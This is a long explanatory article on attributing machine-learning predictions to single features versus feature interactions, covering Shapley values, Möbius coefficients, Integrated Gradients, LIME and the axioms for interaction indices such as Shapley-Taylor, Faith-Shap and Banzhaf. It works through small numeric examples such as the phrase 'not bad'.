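# Attributing predictions to feature interactions, and how this differs from attributing them to single features

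## What are feature attributions and feature interactions?

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. If the model rates the sentiment of a film review, the features are usually the words, and each word gets a single-feature score, a number for how far it moved the rating up or down. A feature interaction is a joint effect of several features that does not come from adding up their separate effects. For example, "not bad" is mild praise, although "not" and "bad" on their own would each pull most sentiment models towards a negative rating.

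Single-feature scores help people audit models, for instance by showing whether a rating depends on words that connote race, gender or religion. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) describe this use in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They also want scores for interactions, because some tasks require features to act together. Their clearest example is negation. A sentiment model should show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and if nobody can detect one, the network needs fixing.

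### Removing features from an input

A model f takes an input x with n features and returns a single number, which in a classifier is usually the raw score of one class before conversion into probabilities. To learn what a feature contributes, the analyst replaces its value with one from a reference input, called the baseline, and runs the model again. The feature usually can't just be deleted, because most models need a value for every feature. For the baseline, Dhamdhere and colleagues use a zero embedding (a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word), a token outside the model's vocabulary, or the feature's average over the training data. For images, a blurred copy of the picture can serve as the baseline.

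The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features there are 2ⁿ such sets, from the empty set, where every feature takes its baseline value, to the complete input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish several ways to fill in the absent features. The simplest uses the values of one fixed baseline. The interventional version draws many baselines from a reference distribution and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages the outputs over the inputs expected given the features in S, so v(bad) would reflect the words that usually appear around "bad", including "not". They note that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. They regard the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution,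 and changing the baseline alone can alter every score.

Suppose that a sentiment model, with a blank token standing in for any missing word, gives these outputs for the two-word review "not bad" (the numbers are only illustrative):

v(none) = 0, v(not) = −0.2, v(bad) = −0.8, v(both) = +0.4

### The Shapley value

How much of the final +0.4 belongs to "not"? It depends on when the word goes in. Added to a blank review, "not" lowers the output by 0.2. Added after "bad", it raises the output from −0.8 to +0.4, a gain of 1.2. The Shapley value takes no side between these two answers. It puts the features in a random order, adds them one by one, notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over all orders. There are only two orders here:

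- "not" first, then "bad": "not" contributes −0.2 and "bad" contributes +0.6.
- "bad" first, then "not": "bad" contributes −0.8 and "not" contributes +1.2.

The averages are 0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". For n features the same procedure gives

φᵢ = Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i} of [ t! (n − t − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where N is the set of all features and t is the size of T. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of T come before i: they can arrive in t! ways, and the features after i in (n − t − 1)! ways.

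What makes this average attractive is that four axioms leave no alternative to it as a rule for scoring single features:

- Linearity: if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect on the output receive the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is present, receives zero.
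- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

The example satisfies efficiency, since 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The dummy axiom applies only to a feature that adds nothing to any combination of the other features. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) includes a two-feature model in which the first feature alone contributes x₁, the second alone contributes nothing, and both together contribute x₁ + I. The second feature is not a dummy, because it adds I when the first is present. Its Shapley value is I/2, and the first feature's is x₁ + I/2. In a sentiment model, an intensifier such as "very" might behave like the second feature.

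### When effects do not add

Statisticians had a definition of interaction long before anyone wanted to explain neural networks. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) give a version of it in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*. A function contains a non-additive interaction among a group of features if and only if it cannot be written as a sum of functions, one for each feature in the group, each of which does not depend on that feature. A function of just two features therefore contains an interaction if it cannot be split into one part that depends only on x₁ and another that depends only on x₂. For example, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂ contains an interaction because of its product term, and sin(x₁ + x₂) contains one even though its formula has no product.

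If v for "not bad" were a part for "not" plus a part for "bad", then adding "not" would change the output by the same amount whether or not "bad" was there. In fact the change is −0.2 without "bad" and +1.2 with it. The gap between those two numbers, 1.4, is the pair's discrete derivative. For features i and j in a context T, meaning a set of other features that are already present, the definition is

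Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T),

and here, with T empty, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.4. The name comes from calculus, where a mixed second derivative also measures how the slope in one variable changes as another moves. As for the sign, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, read a positive value as meaning that the presence of i increases what j contributes, and a negative value as meaning that it decreases it. Two words that largely repeat each other, such as "great" and "superb", would typically come out negative.

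For a larger set S, one takes the difference of differences again, once per member. The result is an alternating sum over the subsets L of S:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L).

For three features the sum has eight terms.

The discrete derivative of two features can depend on which other features are present. Suppose a model outputs 1 for the complete phrase "over the moon" and 0 for every fragment of it. The discrete derivative of "over" and "moon" is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 when "the" is absent, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when "the" is present. To give this pair a single score, we have to choose a context or take a weighted average over contexts.

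### The Möbius coefficients

There is a way to record all of this without choosing. The Möbius coefficient a(S) is what the set S adds to v beyond everything that its subsets have already added. One can build the coefficients from the bottom up. Start with a(∅) = v(∅), and then for each larger set subtract from v(S) the coefficients of all its proper subsets. Written out in full, this gives

a(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

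which is the discrete derivative of S in the empty context. For the example:

| Words in S | v(S) | What the proper subsets already add | a(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| not | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| bad | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| not, bad | +0.4 | 0 − 0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0 | +1.4 |

Because each a(S) is just the remainder after that subtraction, adding everything back must return v:

v(S) = Σ over R ⊆ S of a(R).

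For the whole review, the sum is 0 − 0.2 − 0.8 + 1.4 = 0.4. Tsai and colleagues describe the same identity in terms of switches, which are functions v_R that equal 1 when every member of R is present and 0 otherwise. Any value function is a weighted sum of these switches, with the Möbius coefficients as weights. The sum is exact, but it has one coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,048,576 for a twenty-word sentence.

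The coefficients also give the Shapley value. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives that when feature i joins a set C, the output changes by the sum of a(S ∪ {i}) over all S ⊆ C. Only the coefficients of sets that contain i therefore affect its Shapley value. When features are added in a random order, the coefficient of a set R enters the output when the last member of R is added. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each is credited with a(R)/|R| on average. The Shapley value of "not" is its own −0.2 plus half of the pair's 1.4, which is 0.5. The value of "bad" is −0.8 plus the other half, which is −0.1. In the "over the moon" model, the only non-zero coefficient is the one for all three words, so each word gets a third of it.

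### Local and global, detection and attribution

All the numbers so far are local, meaning that they concern one input and one baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues observe that most of the literature on interactions in statistics and machine learning is global, and looks for interactions that matter across a whole data set. Local and global results can disagree. For example, the function sin(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction, but with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (π, π), the outputs for no feature, either feature and both features are all zero, and so is the pair's discrete derivative. With the same baseline and the input (π/2, π/2), the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the discrete derivative is −2. A local score of zero does not establish that the model is additive, because the score depends only on the few points at which v evaluates the model.

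Detecting an interaction also differs from attributing a score to it, and Tsang and colleagues divide the field roughly along this line. Detection means searching the possible groups of features for those whose members depend on one another. The classical method is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests each candidate group by comparing average outcomes in a data set. The number of candidates grows exponentially with group size, and running so many tests is likely to produce false positives. Some other detectors fit a model with many interaction terms and use a penalty to shrink the unimportant ones to zero. Others trace strong weights from several inputs to a shared unit of a neural network.

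Detecting an interaction in "not bad" only requires showing that 1.4 is not zero. Attribution also requires assigning signed numbers to the words and to the pair, in the units of the model's output. The Möbius coefficients (−0.2, −0.8 and +1.4) are one complete attribution, and they add up to the prediction, 0.4. Adding the +1.4 to the Shapley values (0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad") gives 1.8 instead, because each Shapley value already includes half of the 1.4. An interaction index is a rule for assigning such numbers to every set of features, usually up to some chosen size.

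### Where the ideas came from

The statistical line of work is older. Tsang and colleagues start their timeline in 1843 with John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert, whose agricultural experiments at Rothamsted in England used a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors under study. Ronald Fisher introduced two-way ANOVA in 1925 and argued the following year that only factorial designs could yield information about interactions. The value function applies the same logic to combinations of words in a review instead of combinations of fertilisers.

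The scores came from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can form coalitions. There, v(S) is the worth that coalition S can secure for itself. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, asked what the prospect of playing such a game is worth to a player and found that three axioms determine the answer uniquely. The modern list has four because it states the dummy condition separately, whereas Shapley's efficiency axiom already implied it. As Sobolev states that axiom in *Shapley value*, if the players in T account for all the worth in a game, their payoffs must add up to v(T). The same holds for T plus any one outsider, so the outsider's payoff must be zero, which is the dummy condition. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition.

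In 1959, John Harsanyi introduced what game theorists call dividends. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it, which makes it the same as the Möbius coefficient. Harsanyi showed that splitting every dividend equally among its coalition's members gives the Shapley value. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended v from sets to a continuous function that is linear in each variable and equals v when every player is fully in or fully out. For "not bad", this function is −0.2p − 0.8q + 1.4pq, where p (for "not") and q (for "bad") run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Its coefficients are the Möbius coefficients. The slope in p is −0.2 + 1.4q, and its average as p and q rise together from 0 to 1 is 0.5, the Shapley value of "not".

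None of this work gave a pair of players a score averaged over contexts. Murofushi and Soneda defined one in 1993, borrowing from multiattribute utility theory. In 1999 Grabisch and Roubens supplied axioms and extended the idea to coalitions of any size in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They objected that the Shapley value measures what a player adds on average but does not explain why the player adds so much. Two players may each be worth little alone and a great deal together, or the reverse. Grabisch and Roubens wrote that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction. That seems too strong given the 1993 index, though they may have considered it outside the field because it came from utility theory.

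Machine learning researchers adopted the single-feature part of this work first. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, treats features as players and the prediction as the payoff, and a large family of Shapley-based explanation methods now uses the same idea. Researchers adopted interaction indices later, at first for models built from decision trees. Dhamdhere and colleagues in 2020 and Tsai and colleagues in 2022 then introduced new indices designed for explaining predictions. These were necessary because the four axioms that determine a unique score for single features allow many possible scores for groups.

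## What do single-feature scores hide when features interact?

The Shapley value of "not" in "not bad" is 0.5, the sum of the word's own −0.2 and +0.7, its half of the pair's coefficient. The two parts can't be recovered from the 0.5 alone, because a word that always raised the rating by 0.5, regardless of its neighbors, would have the same score.

### Equal shares

With any number of features, the same equal division gives feature i the Shapley value

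φᵢ = Σ over T ⊆ N with i ∈ T of a(T) / |T|.

The scores therefore include the interactions, but nobody can recover the interactions from the scores. With n features, the formula compresses 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients into n scores. For three features, it compresses seven coefficients into three scores, and infinitely many sets of seven coefficients give the same three scores.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) illustrate the division with a toy image classifier in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. Its output for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it is not. A picture with all three objects scores 5. The book gets its own 3 plus a third of the 2, or about 3.67, and the desk and the lamp get about 0.67 each. A desk adds nothing in this model unless the picture also contains a lamp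 and a book, but it would get the same score in a model where a desk adds 0.67 by itself.

Each feature's share of an interaction shrinks as more features take part. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) considers a language model that treats "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs" as a single idiom. If the idiom's coefficient is 1, each of the five pieces gets 0.2, and a heat map of the sentence would mark all five, including "and", as slightly important.

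A feature's share of an interaction can also cancel its individual effect. Suppose that "not" on its own lowered the rating by 0.7 instead of 0.2, with the other coefficients as before. Its Shapley value would be −0.7 + 0.7 = 0, yet deleting it from "not bad" would take the output from −0.1 to −0.8. A feature with a score of zero can therefore still affect the output, so the converse of the dummy axiom does not hold.

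Equal division is only one way to split a dividend. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as egalitarian and also gives a rule that divides each dividend in proportion to what the members are worth alone. For "not bad" the proportions are 0.2 and 0.8, so "not" gets −0.2 + 0.28 = 0.08 and "bad" gets −0.8 + 1.12 = 0.32. The scores add up to 0.4 under both rules, but the rules rank the two words in opposite orders. The proportional rule breaks the linearity axiom because its shares depend on the model, and I doubt many readers would accept its ranking for this phrase.

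### Three models with the same scores

Take three models of two features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0), with the baseline at zero.

| Model | Output with neither | Output with one | Output with both | Coefficient of the pair | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2·x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 2·max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

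Suppose the output is a risk score and a lender refuses anyone above 1.5. An applicant with both risk factors learns that each contributed 1, removes one of them, and expects the score to fall from 2 to 1. In the additive model it does. In the product model it falls to 0, which is further than the applicant expected. In the maximum model it stays at 2, and the lender refuses again. In all three models, the attribution scores correctly predict the effect of removing both factors, which is all that efficiency guarantees.

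The size of the mistake follows from the coefficients. Removing feature i from the complete input deletes every coefficient whose set contains i, whereas the Shapley value counts only a share of each. The difference is

[v(N) − v(N∖{i})] − φᵢ = Σ over T ⊆ N with i ∈ T of (1 − 1/|T|) · a(T).

A single-feature coefficient adds nothing to the gap between a feature's score and the effect of deleting that feature. A pair's coefficient adds half its value, and the five-piece idiom's coefficient adds four fifths. Deleting "dogs" would remove the full 1, not the 0.2 shown in the heat map.

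Occlusion directly reports the effect of removing each feature. Deng and colleagues prove that it gives every feature in a set the set's full coefficient. The two features then score 1 each in the additive model, 2 each in the product model and 0 each in the maximum model. These scores distinguish the three models, but they add up to 2, 4 and 0, while the output is 2 in every case. A user who reads the two zeros as "neither feature matters" would be badly wrong about the effect of removing both. With many features, a total that differs from the prediction shows that some features interact, but not which ones.

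Duplicated information causes the same kind of problem as the maximum model. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model with features A, B and C, where C always equals B in the data. They rewrite the model to use B in place of C. Its predictions on realistic data stay the same, but the Shapley values of A and B change when computed with the conditional value function. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can report different numbers.

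Features with nearly equal scores often behave differently in practice. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect when the other features are present, and used the comparison to assign one of six labels. In the three models above, the features would be labelled "standalone", "amplified" and "redundant". Across eight tabular data sets and six families of models, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The share depends on the thresholds Oh chose for a relevant effect, though on constructed data the labels matched the known logic in 95% of cases. In a medical-insurance model, the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

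A pair's interaction score can also fail to show how the two features interact. Oh's example compares an OR function with both inputs on to an AND function with only the first input on. If the absent values come equally often from all four combinations of on and off, the first feature's Shapley value is 0.125 in both cases and the pair's interaction is −0.25 in both. Yet the second feature makes the first redundant in the OR function, while in the AND function it prevents the first from having any effect. The difference appears only in the second feature's own score, which is 0.125 for OR and −0.375 for AND.

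### Integrated Gradients

Methods that never mention Shapley values run into the same limit. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from the gradient, the slope of the output in each input variable. The slope at the input itself can mislead. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards, its slope at x = 2 is zero, although x caused the whole rise. The method therefore averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

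IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the product model, both variables equal α at a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x, so the slope in x₁ is 2α, which averages 1. The maximum model has a kink on that line, so its slope does not exist there. We can replace it with the smooth function 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has the same outputs for all four on/off inputs. Its slope in x₁ along the line is 2 − 2α, which also averages 1, so all three models again give scores of 1 and 1.

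Integrated Gradients does not always divide an interaction equally among its variables. Deng and colleagues expand the model as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the inputs, and show that Integrated Gradients divides each product among its variables in proportion to their powers. For x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), x₁ gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1/2. The difference can be larger, as with min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley approach gives each variable 1/2. They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. A user who interpreted the zero for x₂ as its effect on the output would expect no change from setting x₂ to its baseline, but that would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues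 acknowledge in their conclusion that the method does not address interactions between inputs.

One reason attribution methods give different explanations of the same prediction is that they divide interactions among features differently. Another is that they use different baselines. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

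### LIME and other linear fits

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works in four steps:

1. Switch random subsets of words or image patches off, many times over.
2. Run the model on each altered input.
3. Give more weight to the altered inputs that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, usually with a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients, and report those coefficients as the scores.

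LIME's scores for the three models depend on how the inputs are weighted. If all four on/off combinations of the two features count equally and the fitted model has no constant term, each feature scores 1 in the additive model, 2/3 in the product model and 4/3 in the maximum model. These scores differ between the three models, but an additive model in which each feature contributes 2/3 would get the same scores as the product model. The fit to the product model predicts 2/3 with one feature on and 4/3 with both on, while the true outputs are 0 and 2.

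No choice of weights can fix this, because the discrete derivative of every pair is zero in any linear function of on/off features. The product and maximum models have discrete derivatives of +2 and −2, so a linear explanation must be off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four outputs, even with a constant term. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

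Many attribution methods share this problem. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a regression method for estimating Shapley values, all approximate the model with a linear one. They differ in the altered inputs they consider and in how they measure error. The paper also proves that any such explanation, even if it is accurate on one set of altered inputs, has a worst error on some other set that is at least the distance between the model and the nearest linear model. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error.

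### The price of more detail

Reporting interactions takes many more numbers than reporting single-feature scores. An input with 20 features has 20 single-feature scores, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 49,995,000 pairs of pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, and 190 pairs are already close to that range.

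The difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest. Calculating Shapley values directly from their definition requires the model's output for every subset of features, and those outputs are enough to calculate every Möbius coefficient by subtraction, without running the model again. Single-feature methods save computation by avoiding the need for every output. Integrated Gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations to come within 5% of the integral. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs, though an image network took about ten minutes.

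### When one number per feature is enough

Single-feature scores lose no information if the model is additive on all mixtures of the input with the baseline. Every coefficient for a set of two or more features is then zero, each Shapley value equals the feature's own coefficient, and v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over i ∈ S of φᵢ for every subset S. A user can therefore predict the result of removing any features by subtracting their scores. This condition is weaker than requiring the model to be additive everywhere (a generalized additive model), so a sentiment model that handles negation well may still be additive on a review without any negation. How close language models come to meeting the condition on real text has to be measured.

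Single-feature scores also have a firmer axiomatic basis than interaction scores, with uniqueness results for both the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) develops further sets of axioms for the method. The two methods can still disagree, as they do on min(x₁, x₂). The Shapley approach averages over many paths, and the straight-line theorem does not cover such averages.

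Critics question whether the axioms suit the task. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive at all when features interact. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. The objection to additivity is strongest against order-one explanations, which score only single features. Efficiency requires the scores to account for the whole prediction, so those explanations have to include the effects of interactions in the single-feature scores.

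One can check an individual prediction for interactions by removing each feature in turn from the complete input and comparing the change in the output with that feature's Shapley value. This takes only n further runs of the model. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the feature takes part in an interaction. Agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because positive and negative coefficients can cancel in the difference just as they can in the scores.

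## Why do the Shapley axioms not settle how to score interactions?

Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency have natural versions for groups of features, but infinitely many interaction indices satisfy them. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) call the definition of a unique Shapley-based index an open research question. They count three proposals, based on different sets of axioms.

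### The axioms for groups

An interaction index of order k gives a score I(S) to every non-empty set S of at most k features. Tsai and colleagues state the four axioms for such an index as follows:

- Linearity: if v = αv₁ + βv₂, then every set's score in v is α times its score in v₁ plus β times its score in v₂.
- Symmetry: if adding i always has the same effect as adding j, then I(T ∪ {i}) = I(T ∪ {j}) for every set T of fewer than k features that contains neither.
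- Dummy: if adding i never changes v, then every set that contains i scores zero.
- Efficiency: the scores of all sets of up to k features add up to v(N) − v(∅).

When k = 1, these are the axioms for single features. Dhamdhere and colleagues' version of symmetry requires that relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also define a dummy more broadly than Tsai and colleagues do. With v(∅) = 0, their dummy is any feature i that adds the same amount, v({i}), to every set it joins. Their axiom requires that i score v({i}) on its own and that every larger set containing i score zero. In the model x₁ + 5·x₂·x₃, for instance, x₁ always adds 1, so it is a dummy only under the broader definition.

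The two wordings have the same consequences for any index that satisfies linearity and efficiency. Linearity lets us score x₁ and 5·x₂·x₃ separately and add the results. In the first part, x₂ and x₃ never change the output, so every set containing either of them scores zero, and efficiency then gives x₁ the full score of 1. In the second part, x₁ never changes the output, so every set containing x₁ scores zero. An index without efficiency needs the broader wording, because otherwise it could give x₁ a score of 7. Dhamdhere and colleagues took their wording from Grabisch and Roubens, whose index is not efficient.

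### One free number

The function v = c·x₁·x₂·x₃, which is the "over the moon" model when c = 1, has three scores at order one. Symmetry makes them equal and efficiency makes them add up to c, so each is c/3. Sarpong and Commey state the general argument. For the switch of a set T, features outside T score zero by the dummy axiom, and each member of T scores 1/|T| by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity extends the result to every value function.

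At order two there are six scores. Symmetry gives each single feature the same score s and each pair the same score p. The dummy axiom has nothing to act on, since every feature matters when the other two are present. Linearity only makes the scores scale with c. That leaves efficiency:

3s + 3p = c.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The scores s = c/3 and p = 0 satisfy it, and would suggest that the three words act separately. The scores s = 0 and p = c/3 also satisfy it, but would suggest that the words matter only in pairs. Even implausible scores such as s = 10c and p = −29c/3 satisfy it.

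The axioms leave the same freedom even with only two features. In "not bad" the pair's Möbius coefficient is 1.4, and the axioms require only that 2s + p = 1.4, where s is the part that goes to each word and p is the part that goes to the pair. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes a method called Recursive Shapley, which takes the Shapley value of a Shapley value. It satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives 0.35 of the 1.4 to each word and only 0.7 to the pair.

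Adding another efficiency requirement doesn't settle the scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* proposes hierarchical efficiency, which requires a feature's individual effect plus its shares of its interactions to equal its single-feature score. In the three-feature model, each feature belongs to two pairs, so its own score plus half of each pair's score is s + p, which equals c/3 for every solution of the equation above. Any order-two index that satisfies the four axioms gives the Shapley values when its scores are added this way. The axioms don't determine how much of each Shapley value to report as the feature's own and how much as its share of pairs.

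### Why linearity narrows the dispute

Because the Möbius coefficients write any value function as a weighted sum of switches v_R, a linear index must satisfy

I(S) for v = Σ over R ⊆ N of a(R) · [I(S) for v_R].

The way the index divides each switch among the subsets of R determines its scores for every model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a function such as c·x₁·x₂·x₃ a pure interaction, because it is zero whenever one of its features is at the baseline. They restate the other axioms as rules for dividing pure interactions. The dummy axiom restricts shares to subsets of R, symmetry gives equal shares to subsets of equal size, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the whole.

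For a switch with r members and an explanation of order two, these rules leave one equation, r·s + [r(r − 1)/2]·p = 1, where s is the score of each member and p is the score of each pair. One number is therefore free for each r from 2 upwards, which makes 19 free numbers for a twenty-word sentence. At order three, a switch with three or more members has two free numbers.

When pairs have scores of their own, few people would want to leave open how a pure pair's effect is divided. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn settle this with an axiom they call the baseline test for interactions: a pure interaction of at most k features adds nothing to the scores of its smaller subsets. All of the 1.4 in "not bad" then goes to the pair. At order n, where every set has a score, they prove that the Möbius coefficients are the only scores that satisfy a version of this test along with dummy, efficiency and a weak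 form of linearity. The proof does not use symmetry. Indices that pass the test can disagree only about pure interactions of more than k features, which have no score of their own.

The choice can also be described as one of weights. Linearity, symmetry and dummy alone imply that

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of m_s(t) · Δ_S v(T),

where the weights m_s(t) depend only on the sizes of S and T. Fumagalli and colleagues credit this result to Grabisch and Roubens. In the "over the moon" model, the discrete derivative of a pair is 0 without the third word and 1 with it, so p is simply the weight on the context that contains the third word. Efficiency links the weights for pairs to the weights for single features, but it does not determine either.

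### Building pair scores from single-feature scores

Grabisch and Roubens chose the weights with a recursive axiom. For a pair, the axiom sets the score of i and j to the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. For "not bad" this is 1.2 − (−0.2) = 1.4. Scores for triples follow from scores for pairs in the same way, and so on, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value carries over to every order.

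This index does not satisfy efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. The Shapley values of the single features already add up to that difference, so the scores of all larger sets would have to cancel out, and in general they don't. In the "over the moon" model, each word gets 1/3 and each pair gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5 when the output is only 1. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes this index as an extension of the Shapley value made mainly by removing the efficiency axiom. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that without efficiency the index can exaggerate interactions or give them what look like the wrong signs.

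Tsai and colleagues also call the recursive axiom less natural than the original four, and argue that it only serves to guarantee uniqueness. This seems too harsh, because "how much does the presence of j change the score of i?" is a sensible question about a pair. They further object that the scores do not depend on the chosen order. This independence lets an analyst add triples later without revising the pairs, but it rules out efficiency at more than one order unless the added scores happen to sum to zero. InstaSHAP also covers the n-Shapley values, which keep the recursive scores for the largest sets and adjust those for smaller sets so that the total is right.

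### Keeping large interactions out of small scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues restored efficiency and replaced the recursive axiom with interaction distribution. Under this axiom, a pure interaction gives no credit to any of its proper subsets with fewer than k members, so at order two, s = 0 and p = c/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the axiom contains the baseline test and adds a requirement that credit for interactions among more than k features go only to sets of exactly k features. One can accept the baseline test without accepting this added requirement.

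The benefit is that every score below the top order has a simple meaning. In an order-two explanation, a word's own score is its effect on an otherwise blank input, with no part of any interaction mixed in. The pair scores are less clear, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, because they combine true pair effects with shares of the effects of triples and larger sets. Raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

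Tsai and colleagues object that looking only at the blank input ignores most of what a feature does. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. A team of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.2 for every pair in the team, so five people produce 3 units and all eleven produce 0. A person alone produces nothing, so interaction distribution gives every person a score of zero. The scores of the 55 pairs must then add up to zero, and by symmetry each of them is zero too. A reader couldn't tell from these scores that smaller teams are productive. Tsai and colleagues consider scores near 1 for each person and −0.2 for each pair more reasonable, though they grant that zero might seem right for someone who can't do the task alone.

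Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) make a different criticism in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. At order three, interaction distribution gives the pair {x₁, x₂} in c·x₁·x₂·x₃ a score of zero however large c is, but they think the score should grow with c. This is less persuasive than the team example because the triple has its own score of c at order three, so the explanation still shows the interaction.

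The recent Metagame paper also gives an argument for the division that interaction distribution produces. It treats the Shapley value of feature i as the payoff of a new game among the other features, with i always present. The Shapley value of j in that game is a directional score for how j influences i. The scores for the two directions add up to the pair score that Dhamdhere and colleagues' axioms determine. The construction resembles Recursive Shapley, but because it keeps i present, none of a pair's effect goes into the individual scores.

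### Splitting and merging features

Text models may divide the same sentence into different pieces. Patel and colleagues give the example of a review containing "isn't", which one parser keeps as a single token and another splits into "is" and "n't". They want the scores of the two pieces to add up to the score of the whole. Generalized 2-efficiency, which Grabisch and Roubens had introduced earlier, requires this for interactions as well. If a single feature [ij] replaces i and j, so that both are present or both absent, then

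I(S ∪ {[ij]}) in the merged model = I(S ∪ {i}) + I(S ∪ {j}) in the original.

This requirement conflicts with efficiency even at order one. In the "over the moon" model, symmetry and efficiency give each word 1/3. If we merge "over" and "the", two features remain, and the same axioms give each of them 1/2. The merged feature therefore gets 1/2, but its two words got 2/3 in total, so no rule can satisfy all three requirements.

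The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry and 2-efficiency. It averages a feature's contribution over all sets of other features with equal weight, instead of over random orders. In the example, each word then gets 1/4 and the merged feature gets 1/2, as 2-efficiency requires, but the three words' scores add up to only 3/4 of the output.

For larger groups, Patel and colleagues prove that only the Banzhaf interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens had also defined, satisfies four axioms. The first two are symmetry and generalized 2-efficiency. The third, the limit condition, gives the set of all features its own Möbius coefficient as its score. The fourth, monotonicity, requires a set to score higher in one model than in another if its discrete derivative is at least as large in every context and larger in at least one. For "over the moon", merging two words leaves a pair that scores 1 under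 the limit condition. The scores of the two original pairs it replaces must therefore add up to 1, so p must be 1/2.

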